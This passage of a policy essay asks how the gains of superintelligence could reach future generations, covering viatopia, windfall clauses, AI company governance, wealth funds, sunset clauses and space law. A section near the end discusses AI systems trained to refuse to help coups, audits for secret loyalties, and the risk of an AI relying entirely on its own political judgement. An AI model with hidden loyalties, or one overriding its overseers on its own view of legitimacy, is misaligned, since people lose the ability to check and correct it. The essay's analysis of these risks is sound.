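The essay offers two provisional lists. The first adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's *societal* primary goods are useful to a society whatever future its people hope for:

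- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low risk of catastrophe

The second list contains conditions that help a society choose its direction. The society should keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values. Better arguments should win its debates over time, and its decisions should help people achieve what they value. The arrangement should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

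Ana's council could provide everything on the first list. It might claim to meet some conditions on the second, since its rule is very stable and its twelve members may reflect and debate a great deal. It fails mainly because it closes off most possible futures and leaves everyone else's values out of its decisions.

Neither list mentions voting. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill leaves open how widely to distribute power and whether AIs or future generations should have some of it. He strongly favours spreading it widely, because he doubts that any single ruler would find the right values. That gives him a practical reason to give Ana a voice, but the definition of viatopia doesn't guarantee her one, since rule by twelve people could qualify if they were better at steering.

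The idea of viatopia grew out of the long reflection, a long period spent working out what a good society would be, which MacAskill promoted with Toby Ord. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but there could be others. For example, a society might never agree on an answer and still do very well because groups with different ideals trade with one another.

Utopians choose an ideal society and aim directly for it. Someone convinced of utilitarianism, for example, might build a utilitarian superintelligence and hand everything over to it. MacAskill objects that earlier generations were just as confident about their utopias, many of which now look horrible.

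At the other extreme, piecemeal reformers follow the philosopher Karl Popper in fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, without any grand vision. MacAskill thinks this leaves them unable to decide between, for example, rushing to cure diseases with AI and slowing down to avoid a permanent dictatorship. Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that piecemeal reformers could hardly ignore the risk of AI killing everyone soon, since that would be an urgent problem too. The two approaches differ more over decisions that hurt nobody for decades. A treaty dividing up distant star systems, for example, might bind people forever even though it wouldn't solve or cause any urgent problem in 2035.

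On a forum that republished the essay as *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim*, a commenter, Simon, suggested that markets might already be a route to viatopia, and that governments would need only to prevent monopolies and tax activities that harm others. Another commenter, Toby, replied that an efficient market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world with one delighted owner and eight billion miserable people can meet that condition. Simon agreed that redistribution was an important part of the proposal.

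Charbel Raphael, another commenter, would combine the approaches. Countries would experiment locally and keep a budget for urgent problems, with viatopia as their shared general direction. His principles for anyone building superintelligence include sharing the abundance and keeping systems correctable. MacAskill's lists don't state either principle outright.

### The costs of waiting

Keeping options open means giving up what we could gain by choosing among them. A student who keeps every career possible by never choosing a subject will never become a doctor. If humanity left other star systems unclaimed for a thousand years, it would lose whatever people might have built there, and someone would have to stop anybody who tried to claim them early. Some options, such as bringing back slavery, should be closed. Deciding which ones to keep open requires the kind of moral judgement that viatopia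 is supposed to postpone.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter asks whether society should remain a viatopia, or waystation, indefinitely, worrying that people would eventually leave it for something that only seemed excellent to them. Permanent openness would reduce that danger, but it would also prevent people from giving their grandchildren any irreversible guarantee.

Another reader objects to MacAskill's use of "we". This reader argues that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, and that those who do discuss it can't agree. In practice, a government or company would have to run the waystation, and it might be reluctant to give up that role.

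MacAskill likes Wiblin's comparison with the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which fixed a procedure and left later people a good deal of freedom to change the results. But a procedure that allows amendments is most useful to the people who can take part in it. The delegates included no women and no enslaved people, and slavery remained legal in parts of the country for another 78 years.

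Delay can also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 300 million more deaths. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 3.75 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. Utilitarians who also count future people would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction.

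This calculation is a serious objection to postponing superintelligence, but a weaker objection to postponing permanent decisions. A society could use AI to cure cancer now and let later generations decide who owns the galaxy. Advanced technology is on MacAskill's first list, so reaching viatopia doesn't require anyone to go without medicine in the meantime.

### Access to AI as a right

Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, propose passing on something more specific, legally guaranteed access to AI. They reason that AI systems learn from knowledge the public produced, and that people without AI will increasingly be at a disadvantage in education, work and public life. They compare this guarantee to public libraries, which lend books to people who couldn't afford to buy them.

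They expect access to shrink because energy and networks can't keep up with demand. Their illustration makes the extreme assumption that 1.47 billion phone users each send 60 AI requests a second at peak times, for a total of 88 billion a second. At one request a minute per phone, the total would be about 25 million a second. But companies already ration their best models by price, so the concern about unequal access doesn't depend on the larger figure.

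The right would give everyone fair access now, perhaps by sharing out computing capacity according to a fairness rule, and would limit energy use so that today's consumption doesn't burden later generations. Crowcroft and colleagues also want to run more AI on local devices and in small regional data centres, which would leave less of it under central control. Existing law requires little of this. The EU's AI Act regulates providers but doesn't guarantee access, and compliance with UNESCO's call for equitable access is voluntary.

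The council could satisfy most of this proposal. Ana already has an excellent AI doctor and tutor, and the council could power them with clean energy. She can ask the AI anything, but she can't change the instructions it follows when it polices her street. A legal right to AI would help her only if a court could enforce it against the council, so she would need something like Rawls's just institutions first.

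### Three tests

Santos Campos points out in *Intergenerational justice* that we can predict some of what later people will need but can never hear what they think of our choices. If justice requires political voice, the most the living can do is leave later people institutions in which they have a voice of their own.

The table applies the theories to a rich future that a few people control. Some entries are inferences, since most of the theories were written before this question arose.

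| Theory | Does material wealth suffice? | Is political voice required? | Must later people be able to reverse inherited choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | No | Yes, as a basic liberty | Yes, though basic liberties may be entrenched |
| Barry | No | Yes, as a vital interest | Yes, if a choice stops them living by their own ideas |
| Sufficiency, measured by basic needs | Yes, if everyone has enough | Only to protect the minimum | Only if a choice threatens the minimum |
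| Capabilities | No | Yes | Yes, if a choice removes a central capability |
| Utilitarianism | Yes, if it produces the most wellbeing | Only if it raises wellbeing | Usually, because founders make mistakes |
| Viatopia | No | Not by definition, but MacAskill favours it | Yes, for most large choices |
| AI access as a right | No, people also need access to AI | No | Not addressed, apart from limits on energy use |

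A transition that left most people destitute while a few families owned the machines would be wrong under all of these theories. A utilitarian would object because a thousand dollars does far more for a hungry person than for a trillionaire, and a sufficiency theorist would object because the hungry person doesn't have enough. Rawls and Barry would add that such a society is unjust.

They also nearly agree in rejecting Rui's constitution, which forbids elections and can never change. Rawls, Barry and Nussbaum would reject it however rich it made him. A utilitarian would reject it because it preserves the founders' errors, and MacAskill would reject it because it ends any chance of steering toward a better future. Even someone who cares only about basic needs should worry that Rui's descendants couldn't fix the system if it stopped feeding them.

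Barrett and Schmidt expect this kind of agreement to be common in practice. States that protect human rights and guarantee a decent minimum income probably also do better over the long term. Unjust institutions tend to last, partly because the people who benefit from them shape the rules. Free societies are less likely to fix one set of values in place, which should appeal to anyone who is unsure what the right values are.

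There is much less agreement about digital minds. Barry's theory begins with the equality of human beings, and Crowcroft and colleagues want a right for citizens, whereas a utilitarian counts the welfare of any mind that can feel. A future with a fair human parliament, universal access to AI and a trillion miserable digital workers could satisfy the first two views, but a utilitarian might think it worse than extinction.

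## Which arrangements would spread the gains and keep later choices open?

Ana's council could give away some of its money or power through a contract, a fund or a law. Whether this helped her great-grandchildren would depend on whether the arrangement pays people who have not been born yet, whether those now in control can undo it, and whether later people can change it.

It is hard to do well on all three. Barring parliament from touching a fund stops a greedy finance minister from raiding it, but also stops voters in 2150 from moving the money to a better use. Later generations need arrangements that a few people can't easily undo but that a large majority can still change.

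### Promises made before the money arrives

Promising to give away a fortune costs a company least before it has one. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to donating part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donation would depend on how a company's profits compare with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year.

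| Profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of its profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. Divided among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each. A company whose profits reached half of GWP would owe nearly 22% of GWP.

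A company that thinks it has a 1% chance of such profits would give up only about $650 million in expected present value, by their estimate. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in the same dollars, so a board could plausibly agree to this without breaching its duties to shareholders.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't specify who would receive the money, so later generations would benefit only if the distributors chose to include them. They also concede that a tax might be better overall and that companies might use clever accounting to evade the clause. But a clause needs agreement from a few companies rather than a political majority, and the money can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue.

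No leading AI company appears to have signed one. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps when it restructured in October 2025, by which time enormous profits seemed less remote. If companies can cancel such a promise, it is least reliable when keeping it would start to cost them money.

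Anthropic has promised shares instead of profits. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a fund that starts with 5% of the company's shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would let the board increase the fund to 15%.

The first 5% of Anthropic's shares intended for the public benefit fund is 846.8 million shares, worth about $75 billion at the price on 20 November 2026, or roughly $9 for each person alive. The seven founders' separate pledges to give away 80% of their own shares were worth about $120 billion. But the fund is a subsidiary of the company, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that its recipients and governance were still undecided in late October. Direct payments to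 particular groups are one possibility, but nothing so far guarantees that people born in 2070 will be among the recipients.

### Letting everyone buy in

Nick Bostrom (2025) would rely more on ordinary share ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes one or more AGI companies whose shares people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy. Governments would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. The companies could spread their data centres over several countries, which would make them harder to seize. A foreign government that owned part of the leading company would have somewhat less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

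Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare open investment with a nationalised American project. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, 95.8% of the world would have nothing and the Gini would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a Gini of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, so open investment would be slightly less unequal, even before governments taxed the profits.

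This argument is good for foreigners but weaker for future people. An American born in 2060 would get a stake in a national project with her citizenship at birth. Under open investment, she would need a parent who had bought shares and kept them. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could hold shares for people too poor to invest, and they could do the same for people not yet born.

Bostrom also considers a boom so large that one slightly generous owner of 1,000 galaxies could give ten solar systems to every member of "the existing human population", but he offers several reasons not to count on it. Even then, people born later would depend on their parents to share.

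Bostrom would ideally put the promises to investors into laws and treaties. A treaty against confiscatory taxes, signed in 2030 to reassure shareholders, could still protect their heirs in 2130, when voters might want to tax an industry that took most of the world's income. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, so it would make sense for such a treaty to expire.

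### Taxing capital

If capital income concentrates as Trammell and Patel expect, a tax on it could support people whose parents owned nothing. Any later parliament could raise, lower or repeal the tax, or spend the revenue differently. The owners of the world's most valuable industry would have plenty of money to lobby for repeal.

How much a tax slows growth depends on its design. An annual tax on returns discourages investment in new machines, as Albrecht argued, but a single levy on existing shares does not, provided investors believe it will never be repeated. They may doubt this after a government has taken half of an industry.

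The economists Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that some rich people in Denmark and Sweden do move to avoid wealth taxes, but that raising the top rate by one percentage point would eventually reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2%. Most of these taxpayers had homes and families in Scandinavia. An AI company might find it easier to move its profits abroad, though it would still need customers, electricity and chips.

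Countries can limit this by agreeing on a minimum tax rate. In 2021, more than 130 of them backed a 15% minimum tax on large multinational companies. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals, including most of the leading AI companies, from its main provisions.

### The Alaskan and Norwegian funds

A public wealth fund owns assets for a whole population, so people can benefit without inheriting a share. Alaska's voters set one up in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties goes into the fund's principal, which the government may invest but not spend. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend from the earnings to residents of all ages, including children born long after most of the oil was pumped.

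The principal is well protected because politicians could spend it only if two-thirds of each house of the legislature proposed an amendment and a majority of voters approved it. This is close to the ideal of an arrangement that the public can change but officials cannot undo alone.

The dividend is much less secure, because legislators can spend the fund's earnings by an ordinary majority. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap, and Alaska's supreme court ruled that he had the authority to do so. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but that amount bought less than a third as much in 2025. Over the same period, the fund grew to more than $80 billion. Alaskans' grandchildren stand to inherit the fund, but the politicians in office at the time will decide how much of it they receive as cash.

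The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment in the state, although more people worked part-time. The payments therefore don't seem to have done the economic harm that critics might expect.

Norway saves more and pays no dividends to individuals. The government puts its net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests only abroad, and parliament transfers some of the money to the ordinary budget. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government should spend no more over time than the fund's expected real return, which the government first estimated at 4% and later at 3%. The fund received its first deposit in 1996 and is now worth about $2 trillion, more than half of it from investment returns.

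The Norwegian rule is only a political guideline, and a simple majority in parliament could ignore it. It has held because the main parties support it, the accounts are public, and voters expect to benefit. Governments have spent above the guideline in bad years, such as 2020, and then cut back.

The Canadian province of Alberta had less success with an ordinary law. It started its oil fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska. In the early 1980s it halved the share of oil revenue going into the fund, and in 1987 it stopped the deposits. A legal lock would probably have helped. Norway managed without one, but a country that doesn't have Norway's politics would be wise to use it.

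### Public stakes in AI companies

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) gives the threshold for the tax as $200 million in annual sales. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay out 5% a year, which is about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans.

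That is roughly what Alaska pays, and it is far too little to live on. To give everyone $30,000 a year, the figure used earlier for a decent life, the fund would need to be worth about $200 trillion. Sanders's office expects the fund to cover much more if AI companies keep growing, which is also when people would most need it.

The more a fund pays out now, the less it can pay later. Suppose this fund earns 5% a year after inflation and the population stays the same. If it pays out the full 5%, everyone gets $1,030 a year indefinitely. If it follows Norway's example and pays out only 3%, everyone gets $618 at first, but the annual payment passes $1,030 after 26 years and reaches about $2,700 after 75. The people who would gain most from the lower payout can't vote for it because they are still children or not yet born.

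Congress can also repeal an ordinary act by passing another one. If each new Congress had a 5% chance of emptying the fund, the fund would have only a 15% chance of lasting until 2100.

Lichtenberg (2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*) reported in June that President Trump also said he favoured some form of public "partnership" in AI companies. At the time, no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans such a stake, according to Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

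Some of the companies have made similar suggestions. In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. The Decoder reports that the fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and across the economy. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that the gains could otherwise concentrate in "firms like OpenAI". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its proposals early and exploratory.

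According to *Financial Times* reporting cited in the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that each leading AI company put 5% of its shares into a fund that would pay both the government and citizens. The post argues that this is far too little. On Sanders's valuations, 5% of the industry would pay each American about $100 a year.

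Critics of the Sanders bill have several good points. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. An oil field, for example, can't move to another country. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to push AI companies offshore and weaken American ones against their rivals.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that ownership would give the government major control of the companies and a strong incentive never to let them fail. That may appeal to the companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government that depends on AI dividends will hesitate to restrict the products that generate them.

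The bill would also move a great deal of power from companies to the state. A seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. These checks are real, but one party can control the presidency and both houses of Congress at once. A government with half the votes in every large AI company and an income that doesn't depend on taxpayers could need its citizens even less than the oil states do.

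A fund would reduce the danger if it held non-voting shares and paid its dividends directly to individuals, so that the treasury never came to rely on that income. But this would leave control of the companies where it is now, which is also a problem.

### Who controls the companies

Anthropic, which began selling shares to the public in November 2026, gives its public shareholders very little power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. A single "Class F" share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Zinner calculates in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' share can decide the other three.

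The trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. Ana's council replaces its members in much the same way. The trust is far less powerful, because Anthropic has competitors, has to obey the law, and has no army. But if one AI company came to dominate the economy, people born later would have no say in who sat on its trust.

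In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that the founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. With normal human lifespans, the founders' control should end within a few decades, but if AI produced a cure for ageing, it might last for centuries. A fixed end date would avoid this, and some investors' groups already ask companies to phase out founders' extra votes after seven years.

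Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This power makes it easier to remove trustees who do badly, but it leaves the decision with insiders.

OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. In the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth around $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. It can appoint and remove all the company's directors. At the time, though, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation provided little outside oversight.

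Both companies have purposes that could include later generations. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. This excludes future people and most people alive today, because they own no shares.

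### Accords and bills

Governments could impose outside checks, and several proposals appeared in the autumn of 2026. In September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported its deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Separately from the wealth fund bill, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which *Reason* described in November.

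| | What it would do | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. | Any company that stops complying, or the White House |
| Amodei's proposals | Require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside companies, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | A later Congress, if this one passes them |
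| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | A later Congress, if this one passes it |

These measures would help later generations mainly by making a catastrophe less likely or by leaving more time to decide. None of them, as reported, gives those generations money, rights or a representative.

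Amodei's waiting period could also slow the concentration of power. If a company had to wait 90 days after each big improvement, it could make at most 16 in the four years between presidential elections, which might be slow enough for voters and courts to respond.

The ban would preserve more choices than anything else in the table, because people could still decide to build superintelligence later, but they couldn't easily undo it once it was built. The ban would also delay any medicines that superintelligence might discover. And unless other countries joined the ban, the first superintelligence might belong to one of them.

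Each of these measures gives someone in government more influence over AI. Officials who can block dangerous training runs could also use that power against a company that competes with the president's friends. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would end up controlling the rules. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal in court.

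### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Jefferson wanted every law to work this way. This appeals to later generations because supporters of an old law need a majority to keep it, so opponents don't need one to repeal it.

Legislators often renew expiring laws without much thought. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act gave the American government new surveillance powers, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, and it kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Texas has done better with a special commission that has reviewed state agencies about every twelve years since the late 1970s. The legislature has abolished several dozen of those agencies.

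Sunset clauses can also remove protections, so they are better suited to powers than to the rights that protect people from those powers. A key section of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 stopped certain places with a record of racial discrimination from changing their election rules without federal approval. The section was temporary, and its supporters had to win renewals in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. If Ana's allowance expired every ten years, the council could end it by not renewing it.

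Sunset clauses are harder to implement when an AI enforces the law, but they also matter more. The AI would have to be designed to stop when a law expired, or someone else would need to be able to switch it off. The safest design might give the AI no authority by default, so that its robots stayed in their depots unless a recent vote had authorised them. Rui would then not have to defeat the AI to free himself from the constitution.

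### Asking the voters again

A constitution can also require a regular vote on whether to rewrite it. Fourteen American states require one every ten to twenty years, and New York has had such a rule since 1846.

Voters nearly always refuse to call a constitutional convention. About 83% of New Yorkers voted against one in 2017, as did about 70% of Alaskans in 2022, when some supporters wanted a convention to guarantee the oil dividend. Between Rhode Island's convention in 1986 and the end of 2024, no automatic vote in any state led to another. In Maryland in 2010, most people who answered the question voted yes, but the state required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, and too many had left the question blank.

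The votes could still be useful. People may be fairly satisfied with their constitutions, or may find it easier to amend them one piece at a time. Opponents also warn that well-funded groups could take over a convention and remove existing rights. That fear is reasonable if a few companies own the AI that most delegates would consult. One answer is to choose some delegates by lottery and require voters to approve whatever the convention proposes.

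Rui would be far better off with a guaranteed vote every twenty years, even if his neighbours always voted to keep the constitution, because they would then be living under it by choice.

### Commissioners for future generations

A few countries have appointed officials to speak for people who can't yet vote. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. Public bodies must consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and the commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations. The public bodies must follow the recommendations or publish their reasons for refusing.

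Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. This is the commissioner's best-known success, but it may not have been her doing, because the first minister also cited the motorway's cost. In a case the same year about closing a school, a judge considered the law's duties too general for a court to enforce.

Stronger offices haven't lasted. From 2001, Israel's parliament had a commissioner who could examine most bills outside defence and foreign affairs and could delay votes by demanding time to prepare an opinion. Members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. They didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006 and later abolished the post.

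Hungary's commissioner started work in 2008 with a staff of lawyers and scientists. He investigated hundreds of complaints, mostly about the environment, and could go to court. In 2012 the government merged the office into the general ombudsman's, where his successor became a deputy with fewer powers.

Three offices are too few to prove anything, but the pattern makes sense. A government has more reason to abolish an office that can delay its plans than one that can only advise. Constitutional protection and a guaranteed budget would help a strong office survive, but they would also make it harder to remove a commissioner who had started serving an AI company or who confidently misjudged what people in 2150 will want. It therefore seems wiser to let a commissioner delay irreversible decisions and force a public debate than to let the commissioner make those decisions.

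### AI that refuses to help

Human soldiers and clerks can refuse to take part in a coup, and AI systems could be trained to do the same. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They also recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and adopting rules that stop any one leader from having sole access to the most capable systems.

Some developers have adopted rules of this kind. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. But the document also states that some specialised models may not fully follow it.

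A company's rule against its AI helping anyone seize power protects later generations only while the company keeps it. Whoever trains a model can train the next version differently, and a government planning a coup might order that change. Outside auditors would need access to the versions that armies and executives use, as well as those sold to the public. There is little evidence so far of how well these rules would work, because nobody is known to have tried to seize a country with an AI workforce.

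The word "illegitimate" also needs a careful definition. An AI that judges legitimacy by existing law would side with the council's constitution against Rui, no matter how many of his neighbours wanted to replace it. An AI that relied entirely on its own judgement would have a lot of power over politics. It would be safer to train AI to refuse to help any small group escape elections, courts and public scrutiny, and not to obstruct a large majority that wants to change the rules peacefully.

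### Rules for space

If whoever reaches a star system first can keep it, rules about space may determine what most future people inherit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory beyond Earth and describes exploration as being for the benefit of all countries. It is less clear about who owns extracted resources. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract in space, and more than fifty countries have since signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which take a similar position.

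The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, requires countries to share the benefits fairly, and mentions the interests of future generations. Fewer than twenty countries have joined, and they don't include the United States, Russia or China.

Even the Outer Space Treaty lets a country withdraw with a year's notice. A government that had just built superintelligence could give notice and start claiming asteroids a year later, or it might violate the treaty and claim them sooner.

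The deep seabed is a discouraging comparison. An international authority has governed mining there since 1994 on the principle of common heritage, but in 2025 the United States, which never joined, decided to issue its own licences. Antarctica is more encouraging. Seven countries claim parts of it, but a treaty signed in 1959 has stopped them from acting on those claims. A later agreement bans mining, and from 2048 any country with voting rights can ask for a conference to review how it is working. This keeps the continent open for later generations and lets them change the rules. The arrangement has probably been easier to maintain because mining under two kilometres of ice would be expensive.

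Governments could treat the solar system similarly, for example by leasing asteroids for fifty years instead of selling them. The rent could go into a fund that paid everyone alive at the time, and each generation could set new terms when the leases ran out. Companies would invest less in a mine they might lose, though fifty years is long enough to profit from most mines on Earth.

Leases would be much harder to enforce around other stars. A message takes a thousand years to reach a system a thousand light years away, so a tenant there could break the lease and not hear the landlord's response for two thousand years. If people want later generations to have any say over those systems, they will probably have to agree on the rules before the first ships leave.
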